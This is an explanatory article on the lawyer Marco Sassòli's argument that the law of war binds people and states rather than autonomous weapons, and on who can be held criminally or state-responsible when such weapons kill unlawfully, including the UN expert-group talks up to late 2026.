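# Marco Sassòli on who the law of war binds: people, not machines, and accountability for autonomous weapons

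## Sassòli, autonomous weapons and the two kinds of legal responsibility

Marco Sassòli is a Swiss and Italian lawyer who specialises in international humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, which limits how armies fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. He holds that this law binds only human beings. In his view, a weapon that picks its own targets can neither obey nor break the rules, and the duties stay with the people who design, program and deploy it and with the state that fields it. Critics of such weapons, including Human Rights Watch, fear an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and no one can be held legally responsible. How far Sassòli's position answers this concern depends partly on which kind of responsibility is meant, because international law provides separately for punishing a person for a war crime and for holding a state responsible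 for a breach.

### Career and writings

Sassòli has both applied and taught the law of war. From 1985 to 1997 he worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that visits prisoners of war and promotes the Geneva Conventions. According to the University of Geneva's staff profile, *Professor Marco Sassòli*, he was deputy head of its legal division, led its delegations in Jordan and Syria, and coordinated its protection work for the former Yugoslavia. He taught in Montreal from 2001 to 2003 and in Geneva from 2004, and he directed the Geneva Academy, an institute for IHL and human rights, from August 2018 to August 2020. He spent a sabbatical in 2011 as legal adviser to the ICRC's delegation in Islamabad, according to the Henry Dunant Prize Foundation's *2024 – Marco Sassòli* (2024). In 2022 he took part in an expert mission on the war in Ukraine,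 according to the Geneva Academy's *Marco Sassòli*.

Sassòli retired in June 2024 with a farewell lecture entitled "My declaration of love for (international) law". The University of Geneva's printed programme, *Evénement en l'honneur du professeur Marco Sassòli*, gives the date as Friday 14 June 2023, but the year must be a misprint. 14 June was a Friday in 2024, and the Fondation Prix Henry Dunant's prize speech for the same occasion, *Hommage au professeur Marco Sassòli* (2024), has the later date. The blog Armed Groups and International Law now lists him as an honorary professor at Geneva.

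Sassòli's fullest treatment of the subject is *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), a 33-page article in *International Law Studies*, the journal of the US Naval War College. He also spoke at an ICRC expert meeting in Geneva in March 2014, and a three-page summary of his talk is blunter and easier to quote. The ICRC printed it that November in its record of the meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014).

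Both texts belong to a dispute that intensified in November 2012, when, as the legal scholar Amoroso recounts, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a ban on autonomous weapons and the US Department of Defense issued a policy on them. Opponents of a ban included Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, who in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) thought the calls for one "misguided" and preferred to regulate the weapons under existing law. The 117 states parties to the UN Conventional Weapons Convention agreed to spend four days on the question in 2014. Sassòli thought that such weapons might one day respect IHL better than soldiers do. He attributed this hope to having seen human beings commit many violations in war, though he admitted that no robots had been present in those wars.

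Sassòli has since returned to the subject. His textbook, *International Humanitarian Law*, came out in 2019, and the publisher's description of the February 2024 second edition lists a new section on meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons. The lawyers Paola Gaeta and Alessandra Spadaro also interviewed him about whether such weapons are compatible with the law of war, for the third episode of their podcast, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: 10 things we want to know*. The Geneva Academy's *New Podcast Series Hosted by Professor Gaeta Discusses the Challenges* (2021) suggests that the episode appeared around the start of September 2021. The episode is part of a research project on the criminal responsibility of the people who use these weapons, the area where Gaeta's team sees the greatest risk of a gap.

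### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system. Most of the legal debate now uses one close to that in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, which defines it as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In practice, a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The system compares these readings with a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of a certain type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match. The user chooses a type of target, an area and a period of time, but does not know in advance which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

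A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, along with some much more complex systems already in service. These include close-in weapon systems, a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can detect, track and fire at a missile by itself, because a sailor couldn't aim in the few seconds available. Some loitering munitions are also autonomous, such as Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives onto the radar and explodes. Militaries mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and ships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene, though the ICRC warns that these limits are loosening.

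A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person controls its attacks. The pilot may sit thousands of kilometres away, but he or she watches the camera feed, chooses the target and releases the missile. A committee of the Council of Europe (2022) made the same distinction in a draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, stating that a human being keeps control of a remote-controlled system throughout. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons considers only autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, so it excludes a drone that flies itself to the battlefield and then waits for orders.

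Software that only advises a human is not an autonomous weapon either. Armies use decision-support systems to sift images and intercepted signals and suggest targets, and a person then decides whether to attack. The distinction is less clear than it is for drones, because a person who approves every suggestion after a glance exercises little judgment. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned the ICRC meeting of "automation bias", the human tendency to defer to computers even where they are badly suited to the decision. Legally, though, a person still chose to attack a particular target, and a court can ask what that person knew.

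In his 2014 article, Sassòli had in mind a more advanced machine than a ship's gun such as the Phalanx. He started from an older ICRC definition of weapons that can learn or adapt their functioning to changing circumstances, and wrote that no existing weapon could yet do what such a system ideally would, which is to pick out and engage targets in an open, unstructured environment. The difference matters mainly for prediction. At the ICRC meeting, one speaker distinguished automatic systems, which follow fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which reason with probabilities and so introduce uncertainty. Sassòli's claim about whom the law binds applies to both a Phalanx and a learning machine, but his condition that people must be able to predict what the weapon will do is much harder to meet for the learning machine.

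He also objected to the popular talk of humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, arguing that people are always involved somewhere, if only in producing and programming the weapon.

### The rules an attack must satisfy

IHL applies to these weapons as to any other, and the states parties to the Conventional Weapons Convention reaffirmed this in 2019. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The principle of distinction allows an attacker to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians, and the attacker must also spare soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Under the principle of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.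 Article 57 adds precautions in attack, a duty to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. According to a comment in the ICRC's online casebook, the state carries out this review itself and in good faith, and nobody can oblige it to publish the result. The comment also notes that the United States, which never joined the Protocol, has formally reviewed its weapons since 1947.

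Some of these rules are harder for a machine to follow than others. Sassòli told the ICRC meeting that the main challenge for distinction is perception, because the system must detect the information that the law makes relevant, including signs that an enemy is surrendering. He thought engineers might solve this one day. Proportionality worried him more. A weapon might estimate the risk to civilians from its sensor data, but the military advantage of a strike depends on the commander's plans and on what both sides are doing elsewhere, so better sensors would not solve the problem. Destroying a bridge may offer a large military advantage at dawn, when an enemy column is on its way to cross it, but almost none at noon if the column has taken another road. Unless somebody updates the weapon, it will keep applying the value from dawn. Sassòli called this the most serious IHL argument against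 weapons that stay fully autonomous for long periods. For the time being, he advised limiting autonomous weapons to high-intensity fighting against declared hostile forces, in situations that require no proportionality assessment.

Sassòli disagrees with many other lawyers about what kind of judgement the rules demand. He sees a targeting decision as an objective assessment of facts. He would welcome an agreed formula for proportionality, for both human operators and machines, but concedes that it might be impossible to model the endless variety of situations. The ICRC holds that distinction, proportionality and precautions all require human judgement in the particular context. If the ICRC is right, better engineering will not be enough. Sassòli's more hopeful view depends on such a formula, or something close to it, and states have not agreed on one.

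### Punishment and reparation

If a soldier deliberately shoots a civilian, a court can send the soldier to prison, and the soldier's state owes reparation. These two consequences come from different bodies of law, each with its own conditions.

To imprison the soldier, a prosecutor must establish individual criminal responsibility. This requires proof that the soldier committed an act that the law defines as a war crime, or took part in it in another punishable way, such as by ordering it. The prosecutor must also prove the mental element (*mens rea*), which as a rule means that the soldier acted with intent and knowledge. Killing a civilian whom the soldier honestly mistook for an enemy fighter is therefore not the crime of deliberately attacking a civilian.

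State responsibility instead requires conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is usually simple when the person belongs to the state's armed forces. Nobody has to show that anyone meant harm, unless the particular rule requires it. A responsible state must stop the breach and make reparation, for example by paying compensation, but it does not face prison or a criminal record. Heyns reminded the ICRC meeting that the purposes also differ, because holding a person accountable can serve retribution, and that aim may be missing when a state or company is held accountable.

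Because the conditions differ, either kind of responsibility can exist without the other. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a house, believing it is an enemy headquarters, and does not check despite having time and a surveillance aircraft overhead. If the strike kills a family, the state must answer for it, because failing to verify the target breaches the duty of precaution. A war-crimes prosecutor has a much weaker case, because the commander did not mean to hit civilians. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), an essay in reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, makes the general point that accidents without intent or knowledge fall outside the definitions of war crimes. The reverse is common in civil wars, where a rebel who executes a prisoner commits a war crime, but no state is responsible unless the law can attribute the rebel's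 conduct to one.

As the law stands, it is right that nobody answers in either way for some deaths. The ICRC's *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (2023) points out that not all harm to civilians is illegal. If a strike on an ammunition depot kills a passer-by, but the attacker took every feasible precaution and expected no excessive harm, no one has broken a rule. Such a death is not an accountability gap, whether a pilot or a machine selected the depot.

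When an autonomous weapon takes the soldier's place, the law is still clear if someone programs or deploys it to kill civilians. The human being commits the crime and the weapon is the tool, as a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly put it, and the state whose forces did this owes reparation as it would for a rifle shot. The hard case is a strike that nobody intended, such as when the weapon mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle. A prosecutor then has to find a person who had the necessary intent or knowledge, and there may be no such person. The state can still be held responsible if the people who chose, tested and launched the weapon on its behalf breached the law.

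## Why the law of war binds people and not machines

Someone can breach the law only if they owed a duty under it. Sassòli holds that only human beings can be addressees of IHL, the persons or bodies on whom its rules place duties. The rest of his argument about autonomous weapons builds on this claim.

### The argument of 2014

At the ICRC's 2014 meeting, Sassòli argued that because a weapon has no duties of its own, people must meet two requirements. They must be able to keep the weapon from doing what its makers do not want, or at least limit its autonomy enough to do so. They must also always be able to predict what it will do, because otherwise they cannot remain responsible for its conduct.

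Sassòli presented control over the machine as a technical assumption and gave no evidence that engineers can achieve it. But he added that people "must" limit the machine's autonomy because the law is not addressed to machines, which turns the assumption into a requirement. For an army deciding whether to buy such a weapon, a failure of control would therefore be a reason not to use the weapon, rather than just a situation that Sassòli's analysis did not cover.

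Sassòli also saw an advantage in machines, which do not feel the hatred or fear that can lead a soldier who knows the rules to shoot a prisoner. He thought it easier to secure compliance from someone building a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier in battle. This advantage also depends on prediction, since a conscientious engineer is little help if the program does things the engineer did not foresee.

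Several of the precautions in Article 57 bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Some lawyers wonder whether this wording requires a human being to plan and decide. Sassòli holds that these people are necessarily human, but that they may be far from the attack in time and place. They must define the parameters within which the weapon attacks, and make sure that it keeps to them and has the information it needs to apply them. A commander could therefore launch a weapon at dawn against air-defence radars 200 kilometres away, be asleep when it strikes, and still comply with the law. But the commander would break the law by carelessly loading a list of radar signatures that included the one at the civilian airport.

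Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and Sassòli judges feasibility by what the people using the machine could do. If a weapon's radar cannot distinguish an army lorry from a bus, its user cannot plead that limitation when a drone with a camera was available to look more closely. Autonomous weapons can also raise the standard. A robot has no survival instinct, so it can hold its fire until the last moment, whereas a soldier might have to shoot earlier to stay alive. Once an army has such a robot, waiting may become a feasible precaution for its commanders.

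Sassòli would judge the weapon against an average soldier, weighing its strengths and weaknesses together, but he wants this comparison made for every attack. The weapon would have to assess the circumstances and signal when it could not carry out an attack and a human being should do so instead. This seems to conflict with his starting point that the law binds people, not machines, because it appears to leave a legal judgement to the machine. The two ideas are compatible only if the comparison is a function that engineers build into the weapon, and the engineers and users keep the duty to get it right.

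### States and armed groups

The Geneva Conventions oblige the states that joined them to respect the rules and ensure respect for them, and IHL also binds organised armed groups, so "only human beings" is too narrow if taken literally. But the ICRC points out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law can work only through the decisions and actions of human beings. For example, a state relies on an officer to look through binoculars and verify a target, and the officer's failure to do so counts as the state's. Sassòli's argument depends only on this point, and in the same talk he accepted that a state can breach the duty of precaution.

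The law already binds states, which are abstract entities, and states could in theory write a treaty that bound machines too. Such a treaty would achieve little, because a duty on a missile would have to work through the people who built and launched it, and they already have duties. A duty on a state is useful because ministers and officers can change what the state does, and the state has money to compensate victims.

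Greater capability would not by itself make software bound by the law of war. A language model can summarise the Geneva Conventions, but nobody can imprison it or collect damages from it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains responsible for the lawfulness of the force used, and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law".

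### A surrender in the afternoon

Suppose a captain activates a loitering munition over a valley at eight in the morning. It has a target profile for one type of enemy armoured vehicle and can stay in the air for ten hours. At three in the afternoon, the crew of such a vehicle stops, climbs onto the hull and raises its hands. The vehicle's shape and heat still match the profile, so the munition dives at it.

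Additional Protocol I forbids attacking people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as having surrendered. These duties bind people rather than the weapon, and on Sassòli's account they fall on different people at different stages of its life.

| When | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | The designers and the state that acquires the weapon | Build it to perceive a change such as a surrender as well as a human being would, and check its legality |
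| Eight in the morning | The captain | Set the type of target, the area and the hours, make sure the weapon keeps to them, and give it the information it needs |
| During the day | The captain and the headquarters staff | Update the weapon when plans or the fighting change |
| Three in the afternoon | Anyone who supervises the weapon and can still stop it | Call off the attack once the surrender is apparent |

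The breach may therefore have happened seven hours before anyone surrendered. Sassòli holds that a weapon must be able to sense who is surrendering before anyone may deploy it, even against declared hostile forces in heavy fighting. A captain who launches a munition without this ability at eight o'clock is at fault from that moment. If the munition has no radio link, nobody can intervene at three, and the outcome depends entirely on what the designers and the captain did earlier.

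The harder case is a munition that usually detects surrenders but misses this one. If the designers tested it properly and the captain used it within its limits, the deaths would be an accident, as they might be if smoke hid the crew's raised hands from a human gunner.

The ICRC doubts that a machine can detect surrender reliably. Soldiers have no agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium, for example, treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may also look much like one about to shoulder it. If the ICRC is right, Sassòli's condition would keep autonomous weapons away from most fighting between people for now.

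### How close to the strike must a human judge?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, holds that every attack requires moral reasoning, which a machine cannot supply. On this view, the captain could not have satisfied the law in the morning, because nobody had yet considered whether to kill this particular crew. The view is somewhat persuasive when human lives are at stake, because a rule against "excessive" harm gives no unit for weighing a child's life against a bridge. A soldier who sees the crew can also decide to spare them for reasons no programmer listed. But the view is harder to reconcile with anti-vehicle mines, which the law restricts but does not ban, even though they explode without anyone reasoning about the particular vehicle. Sassòli rejects the premise that every attack requires moral reasoning, because he regards targeting decisions as factual.

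The ICRC also requires human judgement, but before the weapon is activated. In its October 2025 paper, it treats each engagement of a target as an attack that starts when a human activates the weapon. On this view, the captain's attack on the crew began at eight o'clock. Before activating the munition, the captain had to assess every strike it might make anywhere in the valley during those ten hours, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes, including a surrender.

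Nobody could do this for a busy valley over ten hours. The ICRC accepts this and concludes that users must restrict the targets, area and duration until few outcomes remain possible. It would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A sonar profile of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but a profile of utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may also match trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit weapons that target people directly. For the weapons that remain lawful, it wants human supervision and a way to switch them off in time.

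The law on mines supports the ICRC's timing, because several of that law's rules apply when a soldier lays the mine. The timing also follows from the ICRC's premise. If a human must assess an attack and the weapon needs no human after activation, the assessment has to come before activation. But the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins and whether several strikes count as one attack. Under the ICRC's test, the captain also has to judge kinds of strike in advance, and that judgment can miss a change like the surrender. The people on the armoured vehicle gain protection within seconds, even though the vehicle remains a military objective all day.

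Others hold that IHL regulates how people use weapons and requires no human judgement at the moment of the strike. A shell or a torpedo also lands after the last human decision. The US delegation relied on a similar idea in Geneva at the late-summer 2026 session of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), where states discuss these weapons. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the delegation objected to a draft rule against making civilians the object of attack "by" such weapons. It wanted "by means of" because the weapons are not persons.

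This applies Sassòli's thesis, that the law of war binds people and not machines, to the choice of a preposition. The delegation still opposed a new prohibition based on anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects, arguing that existing prohibitions already covered the matter. Governments can therefore agree that only people and states have duties but disagree about whether those duties need to be stated more explicitly.

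The comparison with artillery is persuasive when the weapon flies for a minute, but less so when it flies for ten hours, because it may hit a vehicle that entered the valley after the captain last thought about it. Sassòli permits the delay, but he also wants an assessment for every attack and, where civilians may be at risk, constant updates about military plans. For long missions, this puts his position closer to the ICRC's than his tolerance of distant planners suggests.

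### Predicting a weapon that learns

Sassòli demands that people always be able to predict what the weapon does, or at least limit its autonomy. Prediction cannot sensibly mean foreseeing each strike, since that would rule out even a Phalanx defending a ship. The alternative of limiting autonomy suggests a weaker requirement. The captain need not know which vehicle the munition will strike, but must know that it will strike only vehicles of that type, in that valley, before six in the evening.

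A system that finished learning before deployment can meet this requirement in principle, because engineers can test the same program the captain will use. In practice this is difficult. Recognition software typically reports a level of confidence, such as 90 per cent that an object is a tank, and the system then plans from that uncertain result. Heyns, the UN expert, told the 2014 meeting that the problem lies more in surroundings too complex for anyone to foresee every interaction than in computers acting randomly.

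Testing can produce an error rate, which a commander can use to predict how often the weapon will fail, but not when. This may help in applying the proportionality rule, which already concerns expected harm. But it is doubtful that a commander who knows that one strike in fifty will hit a civilian lorry has properly directed the attack at military objectives. The rules about intent determine whether that knowledge could also make the commander criminally liable.

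A system that continues to learn after activation creates a different problem, because its limits can change. If the munition starts to treat any lorry travelling near armoured vehicles as a target, the captain's assessment at eight o'clock no longer describes the weapon in the air. The ICRC concludes that weapons that keep learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose joint behaviour users can express only as probabilities. It also objects to fixed systems so opaque that the user cannot understand, predict or explain their output, and likens using them to firing blind.

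The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's provisional draft of 18 December, also sets limits. It prohibits using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. It also calls on states to ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Under this wording, a munition could probably adjust its route around a storm by itself but could not add lorries to its targets.

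The word "predictable" was more contentious. An earlier version had called for effects that were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for the deleted language to be restored. The four terms had returned by the late-summer session, where Pakistan's delegate defended them with an argument close to Sassòli's. The delegate argued that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they can anticipate its behaviour, and that nobody can establish individual accountability afterwards unless the system is traceable and explainable.

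Russia's delegate answered that the terms were unclear and that accepting them without definitions would be a problem, according to the United Nations transcript. In another UN transcript, a different delegation considered it enough for a system to be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable to inform human judgement. Such a qualifier is hard to avoid because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but a captain cannot tell from "adequately" whether one error in fifty is acceptable, or one in five thousand.

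### What states have accepted

States disagree far less about Sassòli's basic thesis than about what to do with it. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles are a political commitment and create no court or penalty. The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) came closer to Sassòli's wording. Under that draft, international humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Naming states and parties also avoids the problem with his phrase "only human beings", which leaves them out. The group had agreed on the sentence only provisionally, pending agreement on the whole text.

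Campaigners for a treaty accept the principle but consider it insufficient. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the expert group in March, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the language on machines and added that responsibility and accountability can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. Sassòli's predictability condition has a similar purpose, though he would let people exercise that control through parameters set hours earlier.

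On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the expert group's final report did not fully reflect its progress but gave states enough to start negotiating a treaty. The convention's review conference in Geneva that November was to decide whether to start negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them.

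The United States instead proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR. The conference decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that most others support. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International, wrote that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

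States agreed on 21 November to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The law of war already governs the use of these weapons, so NPR overstated the result when it reported that they would remain unregulated for at least two years. But states have still not agreed on binding limits on learning, targets or duration, so each army decides how predictable its weapons have to be.

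## Who can be punished: commanders, operators and programmers

Human Rights Watch argues that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, criminal courts will usually have nobody to convict. It first made the argument in 2012. Bonnie Docherty, one of its senior researchers, presented a short version to states in May 2014, and Human Rights Watch published the fullest version, *Mind the Gap*, in April 2015. Sassòli's two texts of 2014 therefore respond to the argument in its early form.

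### The search for a defendant

Nobody in this debate wants to put the weapon itself on trial. It cannot form an intent, international courts try only natural persons, and a machine would not experience a sentence as punishment. Sassòli agrees, and conceded in his article that even the word "violation" does not properly apply to a machine.

Docherty, in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts*, accepted that a court could convict someone who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime. She thought it more likely that the robot would do something unlawful that nobody expected. A commander who did not foresee the act did not intend it, so a prosecutor might turn to superior responsibility, a commander's liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to this. A robot has no guilty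 mind, so it commits no crime for which the commander could answer. The commander also may not know what the robot is about to do, may be unable to stop it in time, and cannot punish it afterwards.

Lack of knowledge is a weaker obstacle than the other three. A commander has a duty to act after receiving sufficiently alarming information, and Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful strike would count as a warning about every robot with the same programming. It probably should, because identical software is likely to repeat a mistake in similar conditions, whereas one soldier's crime reveals little about the next soldier. The warning is useful only if somebody investigates the first strike and tells other commanders.

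Programmers may not have intended or foreseen the strike either, and they usually know less than the commander about where the army will use the weapon. Even when someone intended a crime, the programmer and the operator can each blame the other, which makes the case harder to prove.

Victims could sue for compensation instead, but Human Rights Watch expects most suits to fail, at least in the United States. The law there protects the government from claims over combat, and it usually protects a contractor that built a weapon to the government's precise specifications. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, claims against the government and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon failed under these rules. Even without these protections, a family would have to pay lawyers and software experts in a foreign country and prove that the weapon was defective. A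 civilian's death does not prove a defect, because the law of war permits some incidental deaths. A no-fault fund could compensate families without proof of a defect, but Human Rights Watch does not regard that as accountability, since it would not assign blame to anyone.

At the 2014 ICRC meeting, the UN expert Christof Heyns accepted that people in a "wider loop" build, buy and activate every weapon, but doubted that courts could hold them responsible. An officer could say that superiors had authorised the weapon and that specialists had assessed its risks. A programmer may have written only one component, perhaps for civilian use. Heyns warned that responsibility spread this widely may have no practical effect.

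This goes too far as a statement of criminal law, because courts do not divide a fixed amount of guilt among defendants. Ten people who plan a massacre can all be guilty of it. But knowledge may be divided between people. Suppose an engineer knows that the software confuses buses with armoured vehicles at dusk, and a captain knows that a bus uses the valley road at dusk. If neither tells the other, nobody knows that the weapon will hit the bus. Heyns did see one advantage in the machines. They would record their every move, so investigators might have better evidence than they have about a soldier.

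### Sassòli's reply and its limits

Sassòli starts from the people in Heyns's wider loop. He holds that the law binds only them, so the machine's inability to stand trial creates no special problem.

Sassòli makes human responsibility depend on whether people could predict what the weapon would do, so a prosecutor may not always find a guilty person. Human Rights Watch relies on much the same premise when it says that a commander should not answer for an unforeseeable act. But it wants to ban the weapons, whereas Sassòli would allow those that people can predict and control.

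Sassòli also acknowledged, in the abstract of his 2014 article, that the accountability of those who produce and program autonomous weapons "must be clarified".

 

One difficulty is that an engineer may write the code years before a war. Sassòli suggested that the law of war should cover everything a state does with the aim of having effects in an armed conflict. In any case, he argued, a state that uses a badly programmed weapon fails to take feasible precautions as soon as the conflict starts. "For criminal responsibility, the issue is trickier," he added. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and the engineer may have done nothing since the war began. A court could answer that the crime is complete only when the civilians die, and treat the code as the engineer's contribution to it. In the summary of his talk, Sassòli does not discuss this or say whether a programmer would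 be a perpetrator or an accomplice.

### What a prosecutor must prove

At the International Criminal Court (ICC), a defendant intends a result if he or she means to cause it or knows that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The hard cases involve *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC excludes this state of mind, and confirmed this in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

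Other courts have accepted a lower standard of intent. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National courts also apply their own rules on intent. Whether a commander is found guilty could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

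The prosecutor must also show how the defendant took part. Under the ICC's statute, a perpetrator may commit a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person, even if that person is innocent. An accomplice helps someone else commit the crime, and the statute requires the accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who merely suspects that a customer will misuse a weapon does not have that purpose.

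### Four strikes on a bus

Suppose a captain launches a loitering munition to find armoured vehicles in a valley, and it hits a bus, killing twelve passengers. Who could be convicted depends on why the munition hit the bus.

If a programmer secretly added buses to the target profile, the programmer meant to kill civilians, and both Human Rights Watch and Heyns accept that a court could convict. A captain who launched the weapon without knowing about the code is innocent. The programmer could be treated as having committed the crime through the captain, which is called indirect perpetration. Justice in Conflict reports that the lawyer Paola Gaeta favours adapting this doctrine to autonomous weapons. If the captain knew about the code and launched anyway, the captain is a perpetrator too. The main legal doubt, which Sassòli raises, arises if the programmer finished the work in peacetime.

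**Use outside tested limits.** Suppose engineers tested the munition only in empty desert, and the manual forbids its use near public roads. A captain who knows it cannot tell a bus from an armoured vehicle, and still launches it over a busy road, risks conviction for attacking civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal set a precedent with an older weapon in 2007, when it convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, of crimes that included rocket attacks on Zagreb. The rockets were fired from too far away to hit a specific target, and Martić knew what they would do to a crowded city. A captain who never read the manual would be negligent. Negligence would not normally support a conviction at the ICC, though a military court might punish it as a breach of duty. A colonel who knew the captain was committing the crime of attacking civilians and did nothing could be liable as a superior, because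 the subordinate is a human being.

Suppose a captain launches a weapon knowing that tests show 2 launches in 100 end with a strike on a civilian vehicle. For a single launch, the captain expects the weapon to work and knows only of a 2 per cent risk. That falls well short of knowing that civilians will die, so the ICC is unlikely to convict the captain of intentionally attacking them. A court that accepts recklessness or *dolus eventualis* might convict, especially if the captain had a safer weapon available.

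If a general orders 200 launches and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one strike on a civilian vehicle is about 98 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the general knew such a strike would occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that any general who orders a long artillery bombardment knows that some shells will probably kill civilians, and that the law deals with this mainly through proportionality. Launching a disproportionate attack is a separate war crime at the ICC, but the prosecutor must show that the general knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. An error rate of two in 100 would rarely be enough on its own to prove this.

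The figure may also be wrong. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, points out in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances. States have not agreed on an acceptable rate. An engineer who measured 20 errors in 100 and reported 2 would know something the captain did not, so investigators would need the test records as well as the captain's orders.

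**An unforeseeable failure.** Suppose the engineers tested the munition thoroughly and the captain followed the manual, but an unusual reflection from the bus's new paint made the sensor fail. Nobody had the intent or knowledge required for a war crime, and nobody was careless. This is the case that most concerns Human Rights Watch, and under Sassòli's account nobody could be prosecuted. It is hard to see whom a court ought to punish. But if investigators identify the paint as the cause and the army keeps launching the same munition over the same road, the next strike would result from a known error.

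### Treating the weapon as a subordinate

Some lawyers would fill the gap by treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate. Superior responsibility appeals to prosecutors because it can require less knowledge. At the ICC, it is enough that a military commander should have known about the crimes. Supporters note that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it or confine it to an area, much as with a unit of soldiers.

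Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon in their arsenal. The doctrine assumes a relationship between people. Courts ask whether a commander could give the forces orders, promote or discipline them, and start investigations, and most of these powers make no sense for a munition. Training also relies on a soldier's common sense and basic morality, and the threat of punishment does not deter a machine. Spadaro quotes Sassòli's view that the difference between a weapon and a human being is "not quantitative but qualitative", so a weapon does not become a soldier by becoming more capable.

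Her other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that a superior answers only for a crime that a punishable subordinate has committed in full, including its mental element. A munition cannot have that mental element. Naming the captain as the subordinate doesn't help if the captain honestly believed the weapon would work, because then the captain committed no crime and the colonel has nothing to answer for. Spadaro still finds the doctrine useful for defining what superiors must do to prevent war crimes when their forces use these weapons.

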